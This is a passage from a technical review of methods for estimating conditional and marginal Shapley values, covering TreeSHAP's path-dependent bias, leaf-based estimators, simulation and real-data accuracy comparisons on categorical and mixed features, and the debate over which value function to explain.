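Suppose that 10 of 1,000 drivers are farmers, and that the model predicts an average of 150 dollars for farmers and 100 overall. With $\lambda=10$, the regression estimates $v(\{\text{occupation}\})$ for a farmer as 125 dollars instead of 150. A category with 500 rows would keep 98% of its difference from the overall average. If the model has only one other feature and the other estimates of $v$ are correct, the farmer's Shapley value for occupation is 12.50 dollars too low, and the value for the other feature is too high by the same amount.

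The penalty can help or harm, depending on how far farmers are from the average. If the predictions for farmers have a standard deviation of 40 dollars, an unpenalised average of ten predictions has a standard error of about 13 dollars, while the penalised estimate has a typical error of 26 dollars. But if farmers differed from the average by only 10 dollars, the penalised estimate's typical error would be 8 dollars, less than that of the unpenalised average. Shrinkage therefore improves the estimates for rare categories that are close to the average and worsens them for unusual ones, whose attributions are often the most interesting.

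### Refitting for each model

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that training a surrogate with masked inputs is even harder than training the original model. A surrogate must cover every coalition, but it is trained on the original model's predictions, which lack the random noise of real outcomes. The French network, which had the same layout as the full model, reproduced it with no loss of accuracy on new policies. The objection applies less to separate regressions, because each is no harder than an ordinary one, though there are many more of them.

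Regression also ties the estimates to one model, so an insurer that updates its pricing model has to refit every regression, even if its customers haven't changed. A sampler such as the variational autoencoder describes only the features, so researchers can reuse its samples to explain any model trained on the same data.

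## Reading conditional expectations from tree models

A trained decision tree or ensemble of trees already contains much of the information needed to estimate $v(S)$, because it stores a row count at every node and a prediction at every leaf. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used these numbers to compute Shapley values with TreeSHAP, which needs no extra regressions. TreeSHAP works directly on the trees that make the prediction, unlike conditional inference trees, which model the features.

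TreeSHAP makes no Gaussian assumption. Its path-dependent mode is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, but it accounts for only part of the dependence between features.

### The path-dependent algorithm

For a coalition $S$, the algorithm starts at the root and works down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the individual's own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. If node $t$ holds $n_t$ training rows and has children $\ell$ and $r$, its value is

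$$G(t)=\begin{cases}c_t & \text{if } t \text{ is a leaf with prediction } c_t,\\[2pt] G(\text{the individual's branch}) & \text{if } t \text{ splits on a known feature},\\[2pt] \dfrac{n_\ell}{n_t}\,G(\ell)+\dfrac{n_r}{n_t}\,G(r) & \text{if } t \text{ splits on an unknown feature.}\end{cases}$$

The value at the root is the estimate of $v(S)$. For an ensemble, the estimates for the individual trees add up.

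Suppose a tree for the 100 insured drivers has a single split, on region. It predicts 150 dollars for the 20 city drivers and 87.50 for the other 80, which are the average prices in the two groups. For a driver with a sports car in the city, the algorithm gives $\hat v(\{\text{region}\})=150$. If only the car is known, it has to weight both branches:

$$\hat v(\{\text{car}\})=0.2\cdot150+0.8\cdot87.5=100.$$

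This equals the average prediction when no features are known, so the car gets a Shapley value of 0 and the region gets 50. But half of the sports-car drivers live in the city, so the correct $v(\{\text{car}\})$ is $0.5\cdot150+0.5\cdot87.5=118.75$, which gives the car about 9 and the region about 41.

The car has no effect here because the tree never splits on it. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) shows this algebraically by writing the path-dependent value as a sum over leaves, with one factor for each feature. The factor is 1 for any feature that the path to the leaf doesn't test. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls the underlying independence assumption the "path dependency problem".

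### Why the order of the splits matters

A tree that splits on both features still uses only some of the dependence between them. For example, two larger trees both reproduce all six prices in the insurance table. One separates the city from the other regions at the root and then splits on the car. The other splits on the car first. The table shows the results for the same driver, whose predicted price is 200 dollars.

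| Method | $v(\{\text{car}\})$ | $v(\{\text{region}\})$ | Shapley value of car | Shapley value of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional values | 170 | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| Path-dependent, region first | 152 | 150 | 51 | 49 |
| Path-dependent, car first | 170 | 120 | 75 | 25 |
| Marginal values, either tree | 148 | 120 | 64 | 36 |

When the tree splits on region first and only the car is known, the algorithm gives the city a weight of 20%, its share of all drivers. The algorithm uses the car only at later splits, which don't change that weight. When the tree splits on the car first, the region's weights come from the 20 sports-car drivers, so the estimate of 170 is correct, but the estimate of $v(\{\text{region}\})$ is then wrong.

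The weights at a split therefore reflect the splits above it, but not known features that the tree tests lower down or not at all. A known continuous feature also affects the weights only through the range its value falls in. If the tree has split at age 40, the weights below that split are the same for a driver of 41 and a driver of 80.

One-hot encoding causes a similar problem if each dummy is a separate player. Suppose a tree splits on the suburb dummy at the root, and only the city dummy is known, with a value of 1. The suburb dummy must then be 0, but the algorithm still gives the suburban branch a weight of 30%. Grouping the dummies into one player prevents this contradiction.

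*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two trees that compute the same function and have almost equal impurity, the criterion that training uses to choose splits, so training could easily produce either one. For 27% of the data, TreeSHAP ranks the two features differently depending on the tree. With the example's parameters, the features' TreeSHAP values are −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other. More training data doesn't remove the discrepancy.

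Lundberg and colleagues describe TreeSHAP's Shapley values as exact, but only the way it combines the estimates of $v(S)$ is exact. The slow version runs the recursion for every coalition, which takes time proportional to $TLM2^M$ for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and $M$ features. The fast version tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf, which reduces the time to $TLD^2$ for trees of depth $D$. Lundberg and colleagues checked it against the slow version on thousands of random models. Both versions use the same recursion, so they have the same error in $v(S)$.

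### How large the bias is

In an ensemble, errors from differently ordered trees can partly cancel. Averaging the two insurance trees gives 63 for the car and 37 for the region, closer to the true values than either tree gives alone. But simulations with boosted trees show that large errors can remain.

Aas and colleagues included TreeSHAP in their simulations with XGBoost models trained for 50 boosting rounds. They ran each experiment ten times, each time generating 2,000 new training rows and explaining 100 predictions. With three features, TreeSHAP was slightly more accurate than KernelSHAP when the features were Gaussian or skewed, and less accurate when their distribution had two peaks. With ten Gaussian features, TreeSHAP was slightly more accurate at low and moderate correlations but less accurate at high ones.

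The next table gives the mean absolute error of the Shapley values for ten skewed, heavy-tailed features.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similarity weighting | 0.307 |
| Similarity weighting for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

TreeSHAP had almost the same error as a method that ignores dependence. The Gaussian method's error was about a third as large, even though the features weren't Gaussian. Avoiding the Gaussian assumption therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate, at least with continuous features like these.

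### Using the rows in compatible leaves

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proposes two estimators that keep the tree but replace TreeSHAP's weights. Call a leaf compatible if the individual's known values satisfy every condition on those features along the path to it. If leaf $L_m$ has prediction $c_m$, then for a single tree

$$v(S)=\sum_{m\ \text{compatible}}c_m\,P(X\in L_m\mid X_S=x_S).$$

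This formula is exact. It requires only the probability of each leaf, not the full conditional distribution of the unknown features.

For categorical features, the Discrete estimator takes the training rows that match $x_S$ and computes the share of them that falls in each leaf. In the tree with a single split, half of the sports-car drivers are in the city leaf, so the estimate of $v(\{\text{car}\})$ is 118.75, the correct value. Weighting each leaf's prediction by its share and summing gives the average prediction for the matching rows, so this is the same estimator as counting and has the same problem with sparse data.

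Amoukou and colleagues sort each continuous feature's values into ten bins with equal numbers of rows and train the model on the bins. They cite results on 11 public datasets, where limiting a random forest to ten bins lowered its AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy with a maximum of 1) by at most 0.02. But even five such features have 100,000 possible combinations of bins.

The Leaf estimator avoids exact matching and accepts mixed features. Let $N(L_m)$ be the number of training rows in the leaf, and $N(L_m^S)$ the number that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the known features, whatever their other values. The estimate is

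$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_m c_m\,N(L_m)/N(L_m^S)}{\sum_m N(L_m)/N(L_m^S)},$$

where both sums run over the compatible leaves.

For the city driver, this gives the correct values of 170 and 150 with either of the larger trees. A suburban driver with a sports car shows where bias can enter. If only the region is known, two leaves are compatible:

- The leaf for sports cars in the suburbs predicts 160 dollars. It contains 5 of the 30 drivers who meet its condition on region, a share of 1/6.
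- The leaf for family cars outside the city predicts 80 dollars. It contains 70 of the 80 drivers who meet its condition on region, a share of 7/8.

The shares add up to 1.04 because the second leaf pools the suburbs with the countryside. Dividing by this total gives an estimate of 92.8, close to the true value of 93.3. TreeSHAP gives 90 or 96, depending on the tree. Pooling adds some bias but reduces noise, as it does in conditional inference trees.

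The Leaf estimator still fails for features that the tree never uses. In the tree with a single split, neither leaf has a condition on the car, so the estimate of $v(\{\text{car}\})$ is again 100. In the exclusive-or example, the model depends only on $X_3$, so a tree that splits only on $X_3$ still gives 1/2 instead of 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the estimator converges to the true value if the leaves shrink to points as the amount of data grows. With categorical features, that would require separate leaves for different combinations of categories, even where the prediction is the same.

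### Accuracy and cost of the Leaf estimator

To compare the estimators, Amoukou and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five Gaussian features that had pairwise correlations of 0.7. The outcome was either a linear function of the features plus noise or a deterministic function of them, but the description gives only the linear formula. The model was a random forest according to the main text and a single decision tree according to the appendix. Because they knew the distribution of the features, they could compute the true Shapley values by simulation.

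Each feature's error was measured relative to the size of its true Shapley value. Summed over the five features and averaged over 1,000 new individuals, these relative errors came to 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. Relative errors can be very large when the true value is close to zero, so a few cases may have inflated the averages. TreeSHAP correctly identified the features with the highest and lowest Shapley values 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the Leaf estimator. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent and fell behind as the correlation rose.

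All five features affected the outcome, so this experiment provides little evidence about features that the tree ignores. In a second version with binned features, the Discrete estimator also clearly outperformed TreeSHAP, although those bins are ordinal, not nominal.

The Leaf estimator takes more time than TreeSHAP. Each leaf involves only the features on its path, so the worst-case time doubles with each extra level of depth, but not with each extra feature. This is manageable for XGBoost, whose default maximum depth is 6, but not for very deep trees. Explaining predictions for 1,000 people in census data with 12 features took the Leaf estimator 64 seconds and TreeSHAP 3.3 seconds. With 500 simulated features, the Leaf estimator took 65 seconds and TreeSHAP took 0.1 seconds.

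However, the published proof and pseudocode for the fast algorithm leave out the denominator in the formula for $\hat v(S)$. The algorithm treats each leaf as a separate game, which works only without the denominator, because the denominator combines all the compatible leaves. Leaving it out would change the estimate for the suburban driver from 92.8 to 96.7.

*SHAFF* (2021) applies a related idea, projecting a random forest onto the known features, to measure each feature's importance across the whole population. It doesn't explain individual predictions.

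### The interventional mode

TreeSHAP's interventional mode estimates marginal Shapley values. It combines the individual with one background row at a time, follows the possible mixtures of the two through each tree, and averages the results over the background rows. The estimates depend only on the model's predictions, so the two insurance trees give the same values.

The mode can depend on the software. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* lists interventional as the default in the SHAP library, while *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports that XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent mode.

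Liu and colleagues also show that the path-dependent mode does not reliably estimate the marginal values. Their algorithm, FastPD, computes the marginal value function from all the background rows. Across 96 datasets, they compared the importance that each method gave to individual features and interactions. The path-dependent results differed from FastPD's by more than 30% in 33 datasets. When FastPD used only 100 background rows, its results differed by that much from those using all the rows in only nine datasets.

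In census data, FastPD showed that being of prime working age slightly raised the predicted income of husbands but not of wives. The path-dependent method showed no such interaction for either group. These comparisons use marginal values as the standard, so they don't measure how well either method estimates conditional values.

Using many background rows improves accuracy but used to be slow. With 8,000 background rows and 8,000 predictions to explain, interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds and FastPD took 1.3 seconds. CatBoost's trees use the same split at every node on the same level. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that, because of this structure, the trees' leaf counts are enough to compute marginal values without a background dataset.

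### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on tree ensembles speed up existing calculations without changing what they estimate. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) does this for the path-dependent mode, which it describes as the most widely used in practice, but acknowledges that equivalent trees can get different explanations. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) offers a faster algorithm for several versions of SHAP and takes the marginal expectation as its standard of accuracy.

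TreeSHAP has no simple correction that would make it compute conditional Shapley values exactly and keep it fast. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing these values exactly is #P-hard when the training rows themselves define the distribution, as they do in counting. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that marginal values take polynomial time for tree ensembles that predict a number, even with certain kinds of dependence between features, while conditional values are hard to compute in many settings.

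These results concern exact calculation with many features and do not rule out good approximations. For example, Olsen and Christensen's TabPFN regressions need only a tree ensemble's predictions, so the order of its splits cannot affect the estimates.

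## How accurate the estimators are on categorical and mixed data

In simulations, researchers choose the distribution of the features, so they can calculate the true conditional Shapley values and compare an estimator's results with them. On real data the true values are unknown, so researchers use an indirect score called $\mathrm{MSE}_v$. Four studies from 2020 to 2026 apply one or both measures to mixed data. Only the earliest, by Redelmeier and colleagues, ran the Gaussian method on one-hot encoded features.

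### Two measures of accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy in simulations is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between the estimated and true Shapley values over all features and test individuals. It is in the same units as the model's prediction.

Calculating the true values can take a lot of computing. If every feature is categorical, $v(S)$ is a finite sum, but mixed features require numerical integration. Redelmeier and colleagues kept the integration manageable by explaining only linear models, and Olsen and colleagues reused this setup in their 2022 paper on the autoencoder VAEAC. Even so, calculating the true values for each repetition at each correlation took 52 minutes of processor time with four features and 30 hours with six. The true values for the whole study took 244 days.

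$\mathrm{MSE}_v$, which *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* introduced, avoids this work. It compares the estimates with the model's full predictions for $N$ test individuals:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_{S}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and full ones, and $\hat v(S,x^{(i)})$ is the estimate for individual $i$.

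Even the correct $v(S)$ differs from $f(x)$, so this may seem an odd comparison. The justification is the identity behind the regression estimators, averaged here over coalitions:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_X(f-\hat v)^2=\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_X(f-v)^2+\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_X(v-\hat v)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a smaller error in $v(S)$. The test individuals must not come from the training data, just as when tuning a regressor.

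In the two-feature insurance example, the correct $v(S)$ scores 547, because prices still vary when only the car or only the region is known. Marginal sampling scores 691. The difference of 144 is its mean squared error in $v(S)$, or a typical error of 12 dollars.

One of the two drawbacks Jullum and colleagues point out is that the minimum score, 547 in this example, is unknown for real data, so $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ can rank estimators but can't measure how close any of them is to the truth. However, apart from chance variation in the test data, no estimator can score below the correct $v(S)$, so the gap between an estimator's score and the best score achieved is a lower bound on its mean squared error relative to the correct $v(S)$.

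The other drawback is that $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ evaluates the coalition values, whose errors can cancel in the Shapley formula, as they nearly did for the insured city driver with integer codes. The two measures can also rank methods differently. In a simulation with ten continuous features and 1,000 training rows, Olsen and colleagues found that the Gaussian method scored slightly better than VAEAC on this criterion (0.373 against 0.380), although its Shapley values had an MAE of 0.038 against 0.029. (They call the criterion $\mathrm{EPE}_v$ and use the name $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ for the error against the true $v(S)$.)

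Unequal weights also cause such disagreements. $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ counts every coalition equally. With 14 features, 82% of the coalitions have between five and nine known features, but KernelSHAP gives them only 23% of the total weight. Still, the rankings usually agree. In their 2023 comparison of estimators, Olsen and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between the two measures in their simulations.

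### Categories cut from hidden Gaussian variables

Redelmeier and colleagues started from Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation between every pair, and cut them into categories at fixed points. For four categories, they cut at −0.5, 0 and 1, which gives shares of 31%, 19%, 34% and 16%. The estimators treated the categories as unordered.

The outcome was the sum of one random coefficient for each feature's category, plus a little noise. The model to explain was a linear regression of the same form, fitted to 1,000 rows. Most coefficients were between −2 and 2, which gives a scale for the errors below. For the methods that need numeric columns, Redelmeier and colleagues used dummy variables, computed a Shapley value for each one and added up the values for each feature.

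The table shows the MAE with three features of four categories each, at different correlations between the hidden variables. "Trees" are conditional inference trees, and the Gaussian method used 1,000 samples per coalition.

| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Similarity weighting on dummies | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
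| Gaussian on dummies | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| Trees on dummies | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| Trees on original categories | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.029 |

At a correlation of 0.9, ignoring the dependence between features gives by far the largest error. The Gaussian method cuts that error by 71%, and trees fitted to the original categories cut it by 88%.

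Much of the gap in error between the Gaussian method and the trees seems to come from the dummy variables rather than from the Gaussian assumption. When the trees use dummies too, their error at a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles, to nearly that of the Gaussian method. This is probably because the dummies' Shapley values are added up, since the trees do equally well with and without dummies at a correlation of zero, where the sums are correct for a linear model. Redelmeier and colleagues did not test treating each feature's dummies as one player.

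They write that trees on the original categories always did at least marginally better than the Gaussian method, but their results include exceptions at low correlations. For example, with four features of three categories each and a correlation of 0.3, the Gaussian method had an error of 0.033 and the trees had an error of 0.039.

The experiments with five or more features included only the trees and marginal sampling. With ten features of four categories each and a correlation of 0.9, the trees had an MAE of 0.071 and marginal sampling 0.341. But these figures cover only the 2,000 most likely of more than a million combinations, so they are little evidence of accuracy for unusual individuals, who have the fewest similar rows in the training data.

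The next table gives the MAE for a simulation with two continuous features and two categorical features with four categories each. The Gaussian method used 100 samples per coalition here, a sample size that had made little difference to its accuracy in the first simulation.

| Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.218 | 0.352 | 0.552 | 0.651 |
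| Similarity weighting on dummies | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| Gaussian on dummies | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.242 |
| Trees on dummies | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Trees on original categories | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.092 |

The Gaussian method was the most accurate at correlations from 0.1 to 0.5, but at 0.9 its error was 2.6 times that of trees on the original categories. This is probably because the Gaussian formulas fit a straight line to the probability of a category, which is step-like under strong dependence, while a tree can follow a step by splitting. Dummies can't be the main reason this time, because trees on dummies had only half the Gaussian method's error.

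Redelmeier and colleagues expected the trees to do comparatively better with more categorical features or more categories, as long as the dependence was not weak.

### Why this design favours the Gaussian method

Because the explained model is linear, off-support samples cause no bias, as they could for a tree-based model.

The dependence between features is also the kind that the Gaussian formulas handle best. It comes entirely from correlations between pairs of hidden Gaussian variables, so there is no dependence like that in the exclusive-or example. In the mixed simulation, the two continuous features are jointly Gaussian. No category is rare either, and the smallest has a share of 16% where Redelmeier and colleagues ran the Gaussian method.

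Only the mixed simulation needed a linear model. With purely categorical features, the true Shapley values would have been just as easy to calculate for a tree-based model, but those tests also used linear models. The reported errors for the Gaussian method are therefore probably lower than they would be for nonlinear models, although adding up the dummy variables' Shapley values put that method at a disadvantage.

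### Results for the variational autoencoder

Olsen and colleagues left the Gaussian method out of their mixed-data simulations because one-hot encoding would have made it too slow. They compared VAEAC with marginal sampling and conditional inference trees, again using linear models and categorical features made by binning latent Gaussian variables. The table gives the MAE for two continuous features and two features with four categories each, averaged over 25 repetitions.

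| Training rows | Correlation | Marginal sampling | Trees | VAEAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.093 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.195 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.654 | 0.219 | 0.195 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.646 | 0.063 | 0.049 |

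VAEAC was generally the most accurate at correlations of 0.3 and above, and marginal sampling was best for independent features. When features were dependent, more data barely helped marginal sampling, because its error comes from ignoring the dependence. At a correlation of 0.5, VAEAC's error fell by more than two-thirds as the data grew from 100 to 5,000 rows.

With 1,000 rows, this simulation is almost the same as the 2020 simulation with mixed data, and marginal sampling and the trees had similar errors in both. VAEAC and the Gaussian method can therefore be roughly compared across the two studies, although neither study ran both methods on mixed data. At a correlation of 0.5, the Gaussian method's error of 0.066 is slightly lower than VAEAC's 0.079, but at 0.9 it is almost four times as high as VAEAC's.

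For 10 to 100 mixed features, Olsen and colleagues ranked the methods by $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ on 1,000 sampled coalitions, because calculating the true values would have taken too long. With 50 continuous and 50 binary features at a correlation of 0.9, $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ was 13.3 for marginal sampling, 3.7 for the trees, 4.4 for standard VAEAC, and 2.9 for VAEAC when its training concentrated on the sampled coalitions.

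They write that, at correlations of 0.3 and above, this version of VAEAC lost only once, to standard VAEAC. But their table shows that it also lost to the trees with ten features and a correlation of 0.8, where the trees scored 1.15 and the best version of VAEAC scored 1.25.

### Real data with categorical features

The 2023 comparison by Olsen and colleagues covers many more methods, but its simulations use only continuous features. Its evidence on mixed data comes from two real datasets.

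The Abalone data describe 4,177 marine snails, and the task is to predict their age. Seven features are continuous measurements of size and weight, with an average correlation of 0.89. The only categorical feature is sex, which can be female, male or infant. The model being explained is a projection pursuit regression, which sums smooth functions of weighted combinations of the features.

The Adult dataset contains census data on 30,162 people, with six continuous and eight categorical features, one of which is country of origin, with 41 values. A CatBoost model predicts the probability that a person earns more than $50,000. Olsen and colleagues scored the explanations for 1,044 snails, but memory limits restricted them to 162 people.

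In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen added TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, to this comparison, using the same data, training and test split, and explained models. The next table combines the two studies. The times for TabPFN are on a graphics card and the others are processor times, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Abalone, $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ | Abalone, time | Adult, $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ | Adult, time |
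|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 9.144 | 4 minutes | 0.041 | 1.2 hours |
| Gaussian, Gaussian copula, similarity weighting | not run | | not run | |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.424 | 19 minutes | not run | |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 12 hours | 0.027 | 5.5 days |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.185 | 4 minutes | 0.032 | 14.5 days |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 2.5 hours | 0.027 | 99 days |
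| Separate CatBoost regressions | 1.213 | 18 minutes | 0.026 | 35 days |
| Surrogate neural network | 1.192 | 2 days | 0.045 | 3.5 days |
| Separate TabPFN regressions, average of eight runs | 1.142 | 4 minutes | 0.029 | 3 days |
| Separate TabPFN regressions, single run | 1.144 | 1 minute | 0.029 | 11 hours |

On Abalone, marginal sampling has a typical error in $v(S)$ of at least 2.8 years, based on the distance between its score and TabPFN's. The error is at least 0.5 years for the trees and at least 0.2 years for VAEAC.

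Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN improves on VAEAC by 3.3%, but a percentage change in $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ is hard to interpret when the minimum is unknown. If the correct $v(S)$ scored 1.10, for example, TabPFN would have cut VAEAC's squared error almost in half. The TabPFN version in the table was also trained on real datasets, which may have included Abalone. An older version trained only on synthetic data scored 1.145, so prior exposure probably doesn't explain the result.

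With 162 people, the best methods on Adult score too close together to rank. Marginal sampling has a typical error of at least 12 percentage points, but some methods that account for dependence scored worse. Separate linear regressions scored 0.043, and two surrogate networks scored 0.045 and 0.085.

### The missing Gaussian results

Olsen and colleagues left the Gaussian entries for mixed data blank in their 2023 comparison because they considered the method inapplicable to categorical features. They did not try it on dummy variables, so the blanks are not evidence of large errors.

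In their comparison, Olsen and colleagues also fitted a new model to a version of Abalone without the sex feature. The Gaussian method scored 1.349 and the Gaussian copula 1.223, both better than conditional inference trees (1.393). VAEAC scored 1.182, and Olsen and Christensen later got 1.135 with TabPFN.

The other result comes from data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features, including sex. Olsen and colleagues treated sex, a binary feature, as a number, which let them run every method. The Gaussian method and the copula both scored 0.127, almost as good as separate linear regressions (0.126) and clearly better than the trees (0.158) or marginal sampling (about 0.20). The explained model was linear and most of the other features looked roughly Gaussian, so the Gaussian formulas should work well here. Neither result shows how the Gaussian method would do on a dataset like Adult, with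 many categories and a tree-based model.

### Choosing a method

If every feature is categorical and has few categories, counting is the simplest method to start with. Jullum and colleagues recommend it for such data, but none of the main results tables in these four studies includes it, so the recommendation is based on how the method works rather than on a comparison. When many coalitions have few matching rows, conditional inference trees are a natural replacement, and they did well in the 2020 simulations.

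For mixed features with strong dependence, the evidence favours VAEAC or separate regressions. The Gaussian method on dummies is a reasonable choice if the explained model is close to linear, the categories are common and the correlations are moderate. Each feature's dummies should then form a single player. If the features are nearly independent, marginal sampling is at least as accurate as the more complicated methods and much simpler.

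The number of features mainly affects computing time. Adult required 64 times as many regressions as Abalone, each on about ten times as many rows, and the time for CatBoost rose from 18 minutes to 35 days. Sampling the coalitions or using a single model such as VAEAC limits this growth. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations with mixed data, VAEAC was slower than conditional inference trees with four features, about as fast with six, and faster with ten or more.

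The accuracy of regression methods also depends on how smooth the explained model is. TabPFN and projection pursuit regression did well on the smooth Abalone model, while CatBoost and random forests had the best (lowest) scores among regression methods on the tree-based Adult model. Olsen and Christensen say that TabPFN is only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the explained model isn't smooth. This fits their results on Adult but not on wine quality, where the features are all continuous and the explained model is a random forest. TabPFN's best score there was 0.129, closer to marginal sampling (0.145) than to separate random forests (0.071).

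Whether a long training phase saves time overall depends on the number of predictions to explain. In one of the 2023 simulations, with eight continuous features, conditional inference trees took 14 minutes to explain 250 predictions, or about 3.4 seconds each. Separate CatBoost regressions took almost six minutes to train and then explained all 250 in a tenth of a second, so regression takes less total time after about 100 predictions. The model being explained was slow to run, and with a fast one the trees would take less total time until nearly 400 predictions. Explaining several models also favours sampling methods, because their samples can be reused.

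These rules don't replace testing the methods on the data at hand. shapr reports $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ with every set of explanations, so users can run two or three methods on the same held-out rows and compare the scores.

However, an average over everyone can hide large errors for rare categories. Suppose an estimator is wrong by 30 percentage points in every coalition, but only for people from a country with 1% of the population. This adds 0.0009 to $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, less than the gap between CatBoost and VAEAC on Adult. Calculating the score separately for that group, using only coalitions in which the country is known, would reveal the problem if the group has enough test rows. In other coalitions, even the correct $v(S)$ averages over people from all countries, so a lower score within the group doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate.

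## Whether the conditional expectation is the right target

The accuracy comparisons treated the conditional expectation as the true value, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether conditional or marginal Shapley values give better explanations. Marginal Shapley values don't require estimating conditional distributions, so they don't need the Gaussian assumption.

### One prediction, two explanations

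In the region example, the model is $10B$, where $B$ marks region b. For someone in region b, the conditional values are 3.33 for the region and 3.33 for $B$. The marginal values are 0 for the region and 6.67 for $B$, because changing the region while keeping $B$ fixed never changes the prediction.

Two other models make the same prediction as $10B$ for every individual who can exist.

| Model | Marginal values: region, $B$ | Conditional values: region, $B$ |
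|---|---|---|
| Predicts 10 if $B=1$ | 0, 6.67 | 3.33, 3.33 |
| Predicts 10 if the region is b | 6.67, 0 | 3.33, 3.33 |
| Predicts 10 only if both hold | 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33, 3.33 |

Supporters of marginal values point to the first row, where the 3.33 credits region, a feature the model never reads. Supporters of conditional values reply that the three models make the same prediction as each other for every real person, so an explanation that differs between them depends on people who don't exist. They take the 3.33 to measure the information that region gives about the prediction, since knowing that someone lives in region b is enough to know that the prediction is 10.

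### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue from causality. They treat computing $v(S)$ as an intervention, in which someone sets the inputs in $S$ to fixed values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is $do(X_S=x_S)$. Setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so

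$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. Learning that someone lives in region b is evidence that $B=1$, but typing "b" into the region field is not.

The argument does not require knowing how the features affect one another in the real world. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's real features from the values entered into the model, and assume only that the entered values determine the output. This also limits the conclusion, because if the person moved to another region, $B$ would change too, and the marginal value of zero does not reflect that change.

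Strictly speaking, conditional values satisfy the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to $v$. The region does add to $v$, because it raises the expected prediction from 3.33 to 10. Janzing and colleagues reply that people who want an explanation care about the model $f$, not about $v$.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show with real data how easily conditional Shapley values can give credit to features a model doesn't use. They fitted a linear model to the diabetes data that used only three of the ten features, but the conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature its developers had excluded.

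Conditional Shapley values can also move in the opposite direction to the prediction. In another of their examples, the model is $100x+y$, both features are binary, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. If $x=1$, changing $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the conditional Shapley value of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so it signals a high prediction. The values correctly reflect this association, but someone who relied on them to raise the prediction would change $y$ in the wrong direction.

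The attributions also depend on which unused features the user includes in the explanation. $B$ gets the full 6.67 if the region is left out, 3.33 if it is included, and 2.22 if a second column that duplicates the region is included as well. Users can avoid part of this problem by including only the model's inputs, unless they are looking for the influence of an excluded feature.

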